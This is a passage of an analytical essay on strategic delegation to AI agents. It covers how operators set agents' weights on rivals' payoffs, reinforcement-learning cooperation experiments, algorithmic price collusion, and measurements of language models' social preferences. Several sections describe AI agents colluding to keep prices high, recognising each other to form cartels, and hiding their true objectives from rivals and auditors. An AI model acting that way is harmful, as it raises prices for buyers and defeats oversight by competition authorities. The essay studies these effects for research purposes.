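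In both markets, each operator earns more by adopting the weight, whatever the other does. In the quantity market this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because both operators earn less when both adopt the weight than when neither does, while buyers gain. In the price market, when both adopt it, the operators gain a combined 7 and buyers lose 15.5.

The sign differs between quantity and price competition because rivals respond differently. A selfish agent already maximizes its operator's profit given the rival's action, so a small change in its behavior has almost no direct effect on that profit, and the operator gains or loses mainly through the rival's response. A rival that sets quantities produces less when it faces an aggressive agent, while a rival that sets prices raises its price when it faces a gentle one. Fershtman and Judd observe that each firm wants the other firm's manager, not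 its own, to be cooperative. In price competition, a firm encourages this by making its own agent gentler.

With complements, the result reverses again, and both the makers and consumers lose. The algebra for the camera-body and lens makers is the same as in the quantity market, so they would also settle on λ = −⅓. A set would then cost 9 instead of 8, each maker's profit would fall from 16 to 13.5, and consumer surplus from 8 to 4.5.

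Miller and Pazgal's main result is that when operators choose the weights, the price is the same whether the agents set prices or quantities. When agents choose quantities for the same two differentiated products, selfish agents would produce a price of 0.8*a*. The operators instead choose a negative weight, λ = −γ/(2+γ), which is −0.2 here, and the price falls to 0.75*a*. This is the same price as when the agents set prices and put positive weight on each other's payoffs.

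An operator cares about how its agent behaves, not about λ itself, so it picks whichever weight produces the behaviour it wants. Miller and Pazgal prove that the equivalence between price and quantity competition extends beyond linear demand, provided that owners can induce the same range of behaviour in both. The sign of the weight alone is therefore a poor guide to what buyers pay, since a regulator could find spiteful agents in one market and considerate ones in another, with identical prices in both.

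### An agent that cares alone

An operator may also end up with a caring agent by accident, and the effect on its profit depends on the market. In the earlier quantity example, λ = ½ against a selfish rival cuts the operator's profit from 16 to 11.5 and raises the rival's to 23. In the price market, the same weight earns the operator about 64.04 instead of 64, and the rival about 68.5.

So in the price market, an operator can build in one-sided concern for its rival without losing profit, but the margin is small. Above a weight of about 0.52, the operator earns less than it would with a weight of zero, and at λ = 1 it earns 61.7 while the rival earns 73.5. Even at the operator's best weight, most of the benefit goes to the rival, so each operator would prefer the other to have the considerate agent.

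A visible weight helps its operator only if it changes the rival's behavior, so it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. With the earlier payoffs, an agent with λ = 0.7 always cooperates, but a selfish rival defects regardless, so the cooperating agent's operator gets 0.

### Weights that rivals cannot see

All of this assumes that the rival's agent knows the weight. If it doesn't, it goes on playing as if it faced a selfish agent. An agent with λ = ½ then earns its operator the following:

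| | Both agents selfish | Rival sees λ = ½ | Rival assumes λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity market | 16 | 11.5 | 15 |
| Price market | 64 | 64.04 | 63 |

In the quantity market, the operator is better off if the weight stays secret, because a rival that learns of it produces more. In the price market, the operator makes a tiny gain if the rival knows the weight, but a small loss if the weight is secret.

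A secret weight does not beat λ = 0 in either market. It can't influence the rival, so it only moves the operator's own agent away from its best reply. If weights are secret, both operators therefore choose zero and the market returns to ordinary selfish competition. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows more generally that secret contracts don't change the equilibrium outcomes of a game if everybody knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. The result may not hold without those conditions.

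*Unobserved Delegation* describes other exceptions, in which delegating helps even when nobody can observe it. The benefit depends on whether the agent receives incentives or direct instructions, whether the game may repeat, and how likely the other side is to find out. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* covers another exception, games in which players move in turn and both can sign contracts. Hidden contracts can then support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves. These include outcomes that rely on a threat the principal wouldn't want to carry out in person. For instance, a firm could instruct its agent to flood the market if a newcomer enters. If the newcomer expects this and stays out, the agent never has to carry out the instruction, so the firm has no reason to remove it.

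Where visibility matters, announcing a weight isn't enough, because every operator would like its rivals to believe that its agent cares about their payoffs even when it doesn't. Suppose both operators in the price market announce λ = ⅓, but operator 1 secretly installs a selfish agent. The rival charges 9, the selfish agent charges 8.25, and operator 1 earns 68.1 instead of 67.5.

Fershtman and Judd justify their assumption by saying that firms seldom alter managers' incentive contracts, so managers would eventually learn each other's true incentives through repeated play. Software is easier to change than such a contract. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe system prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model before a user's request, as generally hidden. An operator could publish its prompt, but rivals would still have to trust that the agent runs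 on that prompt and will continue to.

The name of the underlying model is probably less useful, because rivals might learn from it about dispositions common to every copy but not about what the operator added. An audit of the running agent, repeated often enough to catch changes, comes closest to the public contract that the theory requires. Even an auditor with full access might struggle to measure λ. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers can't be sure what a trained model is optimising, and cite recent work disputing that language models have stable preferences that people can steer.

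There is also a legal obstacle. Fershtman and Judd left rivals' profits out of their contracts partly because rewarding a manager for a competitor's profit might be illegal, as a device to aid collusion. An operator in the price market wants its rival to see the weight and would much rather the competition authority didn't. (Clients of the same pricing software may be able to infer each other's settings without publishing anything.)

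Full visibility could also let operators choose weights well above λ = ⅓. If agents can read each other's source code, a possibility that Hadfield and Koh also raise, an operator could build an agent that has λ = 1 if the rival's agent is built the same way and λ = 0 otherwise. If both operators in the price market do this, they charge the joint monopoly price of 12 and earn 72 each. An operator that builds anything else faces a selfish rival and earns at most 64.3. Consumer surplus falls from 128 to 72, so transparency between agents can harm buyers.

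### Whether altruism survives selection

Operators may not calculate any of this. They may just keep the agents that earn well and replace the rest, so that selection sets the weight. Economists have studied this kind of selection since the 1990s as a possible explanation of human altruism. Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, assume that people choose rationally given their preferences, including any weight on others' payoffs, but that only material payoffs decide which preferences spread.

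In their game each player chooses an action $a_i$ and receives

$$a_i(\kappa a_j + m - a_i)$$

where κ measures how one player's action affects the other and *m* is a positive constant. The quantity market is the case κ = −1, and the price market is the case κ = γ. The stable weight is κ/(2−κ), which again gives −⅓ and ⅓. Selection and calculation lead to the same weights because both favour whichever weight earns the most, given how others respond to it.

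Bester and Güth concluded that whether altruism or self-interest is stable depends particularly on whether one player doing more makes the other want to do more or less. Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?*, and Possajennikov (2000) extended the model to spite, which is stable when κ is negative. Players earn more in an altruistic population than in a selfish one, and less in a spiteful one.

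Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) later disputed the model's assumptions in *Evolution of Preferences*. They found that if preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, so altruism can't change the outcome. If preferences are visible and may take any form, a stable outcome must be efficient, which also rules out the weights of −⅓ and ⅓.

The argument for efficiency is that a new type can invade any inefficient population by behaving like everyone else towards the old type and cooperating with its own, which economists call a secret handshake. In the quantity market, where efficiency among sellers means a cartel, agents that recognised each other could each supply 3 units and earn 18, while the rest earned 13.5.

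DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, raise a different problem. The original model excludes agents that take a fixed action and ignore their opponent's preferences. If such agents are allowed, a rational agent with a weight on others is no longer the only stable type. If thinking also carries a penalty, the only stable type in a single game is one that always plays the material Nash equilibrium, which in the quantity market means supplying 4 units.

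They then put agents through many different games. An agent with fixed actions needs a separate setting for each game, while an agent with one weight on others' payoffs can work out what to do in all of them. When the penalty for game-specific settings was large enough, their simulated populations converged on rational agents with a weight on others' payoffs, as in Bester and Güth. The same penalty makes the secret handshake less successful, because mimicking one type while cooperating with another is complicated.

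I expect general-purpose AI agents to resemble the many-game case more than the single-game one, but a firm that needs an agent for one market can hard-code a price cheaply. DiGiovanni and colleagues still assume that agents can see each other's preferences. They cite results showing that players can learn these preferences through repeated encounters under certain conditions, but acknowledge that players often have reason to send false signals.

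### Choosing preferences for a negotiation

Operators have a stronger incentive to choose spite when their agents bargain. Hadfield and Koh describe a preference-selection game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain over a surplus. A person usually does better with an agent that is less desperate for a deal. An operator can set an AI agent's preferences much more freely than those of a human representative, who already has their own. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could start a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus.

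Suppose two agents can share 10 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. An agent offered *x* has an objective of *x* + λ(10 − *x*). A selfish agent accepts any positive amount. At λ = −½ it refuses anything below 3.3, and at λ = −1 anything below 5. If one agent has λ = −1.5 and the other is selfish, the spiteful agent's operator gets at least 6 from any deal. If both have λ = −1.5, each refuses anything below 6, so no deal is possible.

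*Position: Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) treats the whole design of an agent as a move in a game. In its example, two firms' agents negotiate a contract. Each firm picks an expensive or a cheap model, and the second can also give its agent a tool that improves its bargaining position by looking up market prices. Both firms prefer the cheap model whatever the other does, and the second always prefers to add the tool, so each earns 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, the first would have earned 3.91 and the second 4.23.

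The proposed remedy is a mediator, such as the platform on which the agents meet. It might ban some designs, tax or subsidise them, or recommend choices to both sides. Banning the tool raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, though the second firm's share falls slightly, to 3.85.

Like Apt and Schäfer, Madmon and Tennenholtz count only the players' payoffs as social welfare. In the quantity market, a platform that used this measure would ban negative weights. The ban would raise the operators' joint profit from 27 to 32 and reduce buyers' surplus by 8.5.

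### Loyal agents and bad outcomes

If an operator gains by building an agent that doesn't maximise the operator's profit, an agent's loyalty must be distinct from the results it gets. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood measure control (whether each agent does what its principal wants) separately from cooperation (whether the agents do well together). Each depends on both alignment (how similar the preferences are) and capability (how well the agents pursue them).

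The paper scores alignment between an agent and its principal by putting both sets of payoffs on a common scale and measuring the distance between them. A score of 1 means identical preferences and 0 means opposite ones. On the scale used in the paper's experiments, a selfish agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma scores 1, and an agent with λ = 0.7 scores about 0.62. Yet two agents that score 0.62 earn their operators 3 each, compared with 1 each for two agents that score 1.

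Sourbut and colleagues prove that the gap can be almost as large as the payoffs allow. Suppose two agents get 100 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 101 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Perfectly loyal and capable agents both defect, so each operator gets 100 less than under mutual cooperation, a loss of about 98 per cent of the range between the best and worst payoffs. The four measures can occur in any combination, so success on one does not guarantee success on the others.

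Agents that are loyal, capable and fully cooperative will reach an outcome that can't be improved for one principal without hurting another, but it may not have the highest total payoff. If one agent's objective is scaled larger than its principal's real stakes justify, agents that maximise the sum of their objectives will favour that principal.

In simulations on small random games, principals did better when any one measure rose while the others stayed at 0.9, and alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from limited data, since an observer can compare payoffs directly but may never see what a more capable agent would have achieved.

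Sourbut and colleagues don't examine how principals respond to each other's choice of agent, which is the whole subject of strategic delegation.

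## Agents trained by reinforcement learning on mixed rewards

In the models so far, agents choose the best option given known payoffs. An agent trained by reinforcement learning starts with almost no information and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, towards actions that have earned high rewards. To make it act on the operator's chosen weight λ, the designer replaces the agent's own reward $r_i$ with $r_i + \lambda r_j$ at every step and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

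The mixed reward changes the agent's incentives, as in the theory, but it also changes what the agent learns. The agent can learn early from a partner's losses that an action does harm. However, the partner's gains and losses can also obscure the effects of the agent's own actions.

### Stag hunts

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents on a game in which two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. Foraging always gives a payoff of 1. If both players hunt, each gets 2, but a player who hunts alone gets a lower payoff, which the researchers varied. It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt, and also for both to forage. Neither player gains by foraging when the other hunts, so a selfish agent will hunt if it is confident enough that its partner will.

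Suppose that hunting alone pays −2. A selfish agent gains 1 by hunting if its partner hunts and loses 3 if its partner forages, so it hunts only if it expects the partner to hunt at least 75 per cent of the time. If both agents begin by choosing at random, each hunts only half the time, so both drift towards foraging. As each forages more, hunting becomes less worthwhile for the other. An agent that gives weight λ to its partner's payoff also counts the harm to a partner left to hunt alone, which lowers the threshold to 0.75/(1+λ). At λ = 1 the threshold is 37.5 per cent, and hunting is worthwhile even with a partner that chooses at random.

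In the experiments, agents had a λ of either 0 or 1. Giving only one of the two agents a λ of 1 worked almost as well as giving it to both. Once that agent hunts more often, the other earns more by hunting too, so the first agent's operator also profits. Unlike in the pricing models, this works even if λ is secret, because the partner responds to what the agent does over many rounds.

The benefit was less reliable with five agents. Making one agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chances of coordinating when that agent was in the centre and the other four played only with it, but had little influence when everyone played with everyone. In a third game, each agent chose an effort level from 0 to 5, and the lowest level chosen determined the project's value to all the agents. Coordination stayed poor even when every agent was prosocial and the project was very valuable. As in the earlier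 service-quality example, an agent that raises its effort alone lowers its own payoff without improving the result, so concern for the others gives it no reason to do so.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents on small grids. In one game, picking a young plant gave 1 point to the agent that picked it, while picking a mature plant gave 2 points to both. Making one agent prosocial helped, because an agent moving at random often comes across mature plants and learns that waiting earns more points. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent, so the agents mostly learned what happened when they met it alone, and making one agent prosocial made little difference. In a version where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt.

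### Shared orchards

In a stag hunt, a selfish agent will cooperate once it expects its partner to. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied harder cases, in which each agent does best if the others do the work. Groups of five agents moved around a grid for 1,000 steps and earned a reward of 1 for each apple they ate. In a game called Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more uneaten apples are nearby, and an area stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can fine another, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's.

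Agents trained on their own rewards did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then subtracted two penalties from the reward, one for earning less than others ("envy") and one for earning more ("guilt"):

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

As with the inequity aversion described earlier, guilt acts like a positive λ towards poorer agents and envy like a negative λ towards richer ones, so the best settings, α = 5 and β = 0.05, don't translate into a single λ. The agents compared running totals of recent rewards because they received apples at different times.

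Guilt solved the cooperation problem in Cleanup, but only when nearly every agent had it, because selfish agents could exploit guilty ones. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleared large amounts of waste and the group earned a lot. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while a single envious agent among five was enough to stop the overharvesting, because it fined the agents that took too much. However, the fines destroyed a large part of what the group gained. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because fining an idle agent doesn't teach it to clean.

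When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. In both games, selfish behavior is rewarded immediately and does its damage much later, so a learner has trouble connecting the two. A penalty that arrives while the agent is taking too much warns it early. This effect doesn't arise in the theory of fixed payoffs, where agents already know what will happen to the orchard.

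*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* used Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. McKee drew groups of five from populations of 30 agents, each with one of the target angles introduced earlier. At 0° an agent aims to get all the reward itself, at 45° it aims for an even split, and at 90° it aims for the others to get everything. In the table, an equality of 1 means that all agents earned the same.

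| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents trained with a 45° target did little better than selfish ones. This doesn't show that a λ of 1 would fail, because agents that all earn equally little already meet the target.

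Populations of pure altruists earned more reward in total, but a few agents collected most of it, an inequality that is not visible in the total. Each agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some agents had to eat them, so the populations specialised. Most agents served the group while a minority ate, and each agent learned only one half of the task.

The paper concludes that mixed populations produce better all-round agents. The median agent in a mixed population earned 27.8 in Harvest and 14.4 in Cleanup, compared with 15.8 and 4.2 in uniform populations. The evidence that variety itself caused the difference is weaker, because the best mixed populations averaged 75° and the experiment included no uniform population at 75°. At an average of 45°, mixed and uniform populations differed little. Among mixed populations with a high average angle, those with more variety had a slightly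 higher median in Harvest, but the corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, later found that mixed targets also produce varied behaviour in games with other incentive structures. Training an agent to respond to that variety helped it with unfamiliar partners in some situations.

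### Training on changing loyalties

All of these designs fix how an agent's reward depends on the others' payoffs for the whole of training. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, changed this in every episode. Baker divided the agents into random teams, drew random amounts of reward-sharing within each team, and gave every agent only noisy information about who shared with whom. Baker then tested the agents without reward-sharing, so that each agent was rewarded only for its own payoff and had information showing this.

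In one test, two agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both got 2 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected, while a lone defector got 4 and a lone cooperator lost 2. During training, each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.9. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at a discount factor of only 0.5, yet agents trained selfishly still learned to defect every time. Agents whose loyalties changed during training learned to cooperate with each other and to defect more often against a partner that always defected.

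Baker argues that reciprocity emerges because an agent unsure whether its partner is a friend has to watch what the partner does. Consistent with this, reciprocity never emerged when teammates shared rewards fully and every agent knew its team. Baker also argues against training agents that always cooperate with one another, because they would never have encountered a defector and nobody could predict how they would respond to one.

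A more complicated test put three agents in a simulated world with enough food for two. Selfish agents fought, and all three died about equally often. After training on changing loyalties, the agents died less often and earned more reward on average, but one agent could suffer as many as 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode because the other two had formed a coalition and kept it away from the food. Baker rightly counts this as successful team formation, but the excluded agent is in much the same position as a cartel's customers.

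The agents in these tests had λ = 0 but cooperated because of habits they had learned in earlier episodes with shared rewards. If a supplier trained pricing agents this way, the agents might learn to keep prices high through reciprocity, and an auditor who checked only their final reward could not distinguish them from ordinary selfish sellers.

### How much sharing is enough, and too much

More recent work asks how little sharing a group can get by with. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) lets each agent keep a share *s* of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. In the terms used here, the weight on each other agent is

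$$\lambda = \frac{1-s}{(n-1)s}$$

The game's self-interest level is the largest *s* at which every player still prefers to cooperate, and it is closely related to the selfishness level. In the first prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation requires λ = ⅔, each player can keep up to 60 per cent of its own reward and still prefer to cooperate.

A low self-interest level can look more demanding than it is. In the earlier example of a common fund that doubles contributions, agents can keep half of their reward in a group of four, a fifth in a group of ten and a fiftieth in a group of a hundred. The λ they need never exceeds ½, and the share they keep shrinks mainly because each agent divides its concern among more agents.

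*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games with many steps and shows that sharing rewards can partly solve a dilemma. Suppose the fund triples the first half of each contribution but multiplies the second half by only 1.5. In a group of four, agents contribute the first half if they keep less than 75 per cent of their reward, and contribute everything only if they keep less than 37.5 per cent.

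Both papers treat the shares as a contract under which agents hand over part of their reward. This protects an operator better than putting a weight on other agents' payoffs in its agent's objective. In the first prisoner's dilemma, a defector whose partner cooperates only because of such a weight keeps its full reward of 5. Under a contract with *s* = 0.6, the defector keeps 3 and hands 2 to its partner. But every operator must sign the contract, while an operator can give its own agent a weight without the others' agreement.

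The contract and the weight both assume that agents can learn what their incentives favour. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test games for groups of learning agents, reports the smallest amount of reward sharing in each game that achieves at least 95 per cent of the return at the best amount. Every game required some sharing for a good result. When all agents receive the same reward, though, they have trouble telling which of their actions helped, and some contribute nothing while others do the work.

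Partial sharing can be easier to learn from than full sharing because it adds less noise from other agents' rewards. Suppose the rewards of five agents fluctuate independently and by the same amount, for reasons unrelated to what the first agent does. The variance of the first agent's mixed reward is then 1 + 4λ² times the variance of its own reward. This is twice as large at λ = ½ and five times as large at λ = 1, and the agent needs proportionally more trials to detect an effect of a given size. If λ = ½ already makes cooperation worthwhile, raising λ to 1 adds a lot of noise and little benefit.

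An agent with λ = 1 can end up idle even though it has every incentive to help when help is useful. If the other agents are competent, it receives the common reward without having learned anything. Its early, clumsy attempts to help may even lower the group's reward, which teaches it to stay out of the way.

Better learning doesn't protect a prosocial agent from a selfish partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that the partner may exploit the agent if the game is a social dilemma rather than a stag hunt. They add that even in a stag hunt, the agent should play selfishly if its partner is too slow to learn to hunt.

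### Selfish sellers that learn high prices

Selfish agents failed to cooperate in the orchards, but sellers trained by reinforcement learning often learn to charge high prices even when their rewards don't include each other's profit.

Most of this research builds on an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020). Two simulated firms sold slightly different products, with constant costs and demand that didn't fluctuate. Each period, both chose one of 15 prices after seeing the prices from the period before. Their algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table that estimates how much each price is worth after each possible pair of previous prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, counts 225 pairs and so 3,375 entries. After each period, the seller adjusts one entry *Q* by a small step *k*:

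$$Q \leftarrow Q + k\,\big(\pi_i + \delta \max Q' - Q\big)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the profit the seller has just made, δ is its discount factor, and max *Q*′ is its estimate for the best price next period. At first the seller often picks prices at random to fill in the table, and over time it more often picks the price with the highest estimate.

Both sellers had λ = 0, yet they learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. To find out why the prices held, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) describes how the algorithms punished the cut and then gradually returned to the high price. Collusion by threat works the same way in the theory of repeated competition.

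Learning took about a million periods, or 114 years if prices change every hour. Frick points out that sellers can't learn to collude while they are mostly experimenting, because a rival that picks prices at random doesn't punish anyone. He therefore tried newer algorithms that use neural networks and apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. These could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years at the same rate.

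Researchers often report results like these as a profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the highest joint profit. This measure is an imperfect guide to the effect on buyers because profits rise more slowly as the price approaches the joint-profit level. In the earlier market for loose substitutes, the competitive price is 4 and the joint-profit price is 6. A price of 4.8 is 40 per cent of the way from the first to the second but gives a profit gain of 0.64.

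### Learned threats or incomplete learning

Sellers can keep prices high because they have learned that undercutting brings retaliation, or because they never learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues called the first kind of collusion genuine and the second spurious, according to *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026).

The forced price cuts are evidence of genuine collusion. So are some of Frick's results, since in 36 per cent of the cases he tested, punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a cut would have been profitable, though typically by only hundredths of a per cent. An algorithm would have difficulty discovering a gain that small, so cases with such small gains don't clearly belong to either kind.

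Chica and colleagues proved that spurious collusion can occur with ordinary Q-learning. In their proof, every entry in both sellers' tables starts at zero, and both sellers happen to charge the same high price throughout the experimental phase. The entry for that price rises while the entry for undercutting stays at zero, so the sellers keep the high price forever once they stop experimenting. Neither ever punishes the other, and either would earn more by undercutting. The proof establishes that this outcome has a positive probability, but not that it is common, since it relies on one particular run of luck and the same argument works equally well for the competitive price. Chica and colleagues also give conditions under which the final table produces grim trigger, so the same algorithm can lead to both kinds of collusion.

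Other experiments removed the possibility of punishment. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied sellers that choose between a high and a low price and see only their own profits, without even knowing that they have a rival. Such sellers can't retaliate against a price cut they can't see. The results depended on how randomly they experimented:

- Two sellers that keep picking random prices at a constant rate never collude in the long run. Each keeps trying the low price while its rival charges the high one, and so learns that undercutting pays.
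- If the randomness fades away over time, they sometimes collude, depending on what happened early on.
- Two identical sellers whose algorithms involve no randomness always collude. They make the same choice at the same moment, so they only ever compare both charging the high price with both charging the low one.

Experimenting indefinitely costs a firm money, so firms have a reason to prefer algorithms from the two groups that can collude. The result also weakens the case for a popular remedy, forbidding pricing algorithms from responding to competitors' prices.

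Identical sellers may be rare in practice. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) found that it was hard for all sellers to reach supracompetitive profits when their algorithms had different settings. Giving the agents a second objective, learning to model the other agents' behaviour, could restore the high prices.

High prices in a simulation are not always good evidence of collusion. Schlechtinger and colleagues trained groups of three or five sellers with neural networks and found average prices above even the monopoly price, whether or not sellers could see each other's prices. But in the reward formula they give, every consumer buys from one of the sellers however high the prices are. Because higher prices don't reduce total demand, sellers have an obvious reason to raise them together, so the high prices may be due more to how the buyers were simulated than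 to the algorithms.

### Adding a weight to sellers that learn

An experimenter could easily put a weight on the rival's profit in Q-learning by replacing $\pi_i$ in the update with $\pi_i + \lambda\pi_j$ and leaving everything else unchanged. A search found no pricing experiments that vary this weight or model common ownership among learning sellers, although some may exist. Grondin and colleagues change the sellers' objectives, but their addition concerns predicting rivals and puts no value on rivals' profits.

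Such an experiment needs to compare learners that give weight to other agents' payoffs with selfish learners in the same market. Suppose that in the market for loose substitutes, selfish learners settle on a price of 5.2 and learners with λ = ½ settle on 5.4. The weight has then raised the price by 0.2. Comparing 5.4 with the competitive price of 4 would make the effect look seven times as large. If the learners with λ = ½ instead settled on 4.8, the price that theory predicts for them in one-off competition, the weight would have helped buyers by lowering the price by 0.4, even though the price was still above the competitive one. This could happen if learners with λ = ½ were worse at learning to punish.

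The effect of weighting a rival's payoff depends just as much on the learning algorithm. In a game like the one Douglas and colleagues studied, two sellers earn 0.7 each if both charge the high price and 0.3 each if both charge the low price, while a seller that undercuts earns 1 and leaves its rival with 0. If each seller adds half its rival's payoff to its own (λ = ½), the high price gives it a higher objective whatever the rival does: 1.05 against 1 if the rival charges the high price, and 0.5 against 0.45 if it charges the low one. Sellers that never stop experimenting should therefore learn to charge the high price most of the time, whereas selfish ones would learn to compete. Identical sellers that learn without randomness already charge the high price at λ = 0, so the same weight would not change their prices.

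## Measuring how much language models weigh other agents' payoffs

In reinforcement-learning experiments, researchers set λ, the weight on other agents' payoffs, directly in the reward. General-purpose language models have no such preset weight, so researchers have to infer it from the models' choices.

### From a choice to a weight

Suppose a model must choose between two options: 8 for itself and 8 for another agent, or 10 for itself and 2 for the other. If it maximises its own payoff plus λ times the other agent's, it chooses the equal option only when 8 + 8λ is at least 10 + 2λ, so that choice implies a λ of at least ⅓. Further choices narrow the range. For example, if the model also chooses 10 for itself and 5 for the other over 8 each, λ is at most ⅔.

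These bounds assume that the formula is right. A model that prefers equal payoffs would also choose 8 each over 10 for itself and 2 for the other agent. A second choice, between 8 each and 7 for itself and 12 for the other, can help tell the two apart. A model that follows the formula with λ above ¼ would choose 7 and 12, while one with a strong preference for equality would choose 8 each. Economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin gave people two-option choices like these, and *General Social Agents* (2025) fits language-model agents to the human answers using three motives: self-interest, efficiency and inequity aversion.

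The dictator game measures λ more crudely. One player divides a fixed sum, and the other has to accept the split. Each dollar given away costs the giver a dollar, so an agent with λ below 1 should give nothing and one with λ above 1 should give everything. A gift of $50 out of $100 fits the formula only if λ is exactly 1, so a preference for equal shares seems a more likely explanation.

The usual test of social value orientation, the Slider Measure, varies the price of giving. It has six items, each with nine ways to allocate points. In one item, the options run from 100 for the chooser and 50 for the other to 85 each. Choosing 85 each over 100 and 50 costs the chooser 15 and gives the other 35, which implies a λ of at least 0.43. The test turns the average allocations into an angle:

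$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average for other} - 50}{\text{average for self} - 50}\right)$$

An almost selfish chooser scores about 8°. Choosers with λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.9 both score 37° because they make the same six choices. Someone who only wants the two payoffs to be as close as possible also scores 37°. The test can therefore sort people into broad types, such as individualistic or cooperative, but it can't determine the exact value of λ.

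### Chatbots that seemed to weigh both sides equally

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate for language models in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 play six classic games, 30 times in each role, and compared the results with data from 88,595 people, mostly students. They then estimated the value of *b* that best explained the choices, assuming each player maximised *b* times its own payoff plus (1−*b*) times its partner's.

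The best-fitting weight on one's own payoff was 0.5 for both chatbots (λ = 1) and 0.6 for people (λ = ⅔). GPT-4 cooperated in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in 92 per cent of sessions, compared with 45 per cent for people.

In some of the games, the method is biased towards *b* = 0.5, which means equal concern for both players. It measures how far a choice falls short of the best objective value the player could have reached. In a dictator game with *b* = 0.5, every division of the money gives the same value, so equal concern fits perfectly whatever the chatbot chooses. The same is true for the player who decides how much to return in a trust game.

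In the ultimatum game, where the partner can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, complete selfishness best fit GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 offered half in this game too, but a selfish player also has reason to make a fair offer if it expects people to reject a low one.

A search found no direct replication on frontier models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), which tests whether a weight measured in one kind of task predicts behaviour in another.

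### Equal concern in questionnaires, selfishness in games

Abels and colleagues gave three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, fifteen sets of one-off choices, including dictator-style allocations and slider items. Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and the other party's money roughly equally, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.

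The same models then played three games of up to five rounds. In one they could pay into a common fund, in another they could contribute to prevent a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out. The estimated λ was close to zero in every game.

The weight a model gives its partner's payoff is harder to estimate from a repeated game than from a single choice. A model that contributes little may give that payoff little weight, but it may also be planning only one round ahead or repeating its last move. Abels and colleagues estimated these tendencies together with the weights, and separately checked the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The models still earned more for themselves than their questionnaire answers predicted.

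Suppose each token contributed to the common fund returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. The contributor loses a net 0.4, so a model with a λ of 1 should contribute everything and a model with a λ of 0 should contribute nothing. Muse and Qwen mostly behaved as if their λ were 0. Their partners did fairly well in the other two games, but even a selfish player has reason to prevent a shared loss or avoid overusing a resource.

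Explicit instructions had a much more consistent effect. When the researchers described a persona that cared only about its own money, the estimated share of the model's concern that went to the partner's money, rather than its own, averaged 0.05 across the games. When the persona cared only about the partner's money, the share was 0.93. An operator who wants a considerate agent is therefore better off instructing the model to be considerate than relying on its answers to a questionnaire.

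The games also have limits, because the partner was a script whose rule the model knew in advance and each game had only one wording. Still, a weight estimated from one game generally predicted choices in the others quite well, so it may carry over between similar situations even if it doesn't carry over from questionnaires.

### The centipede game

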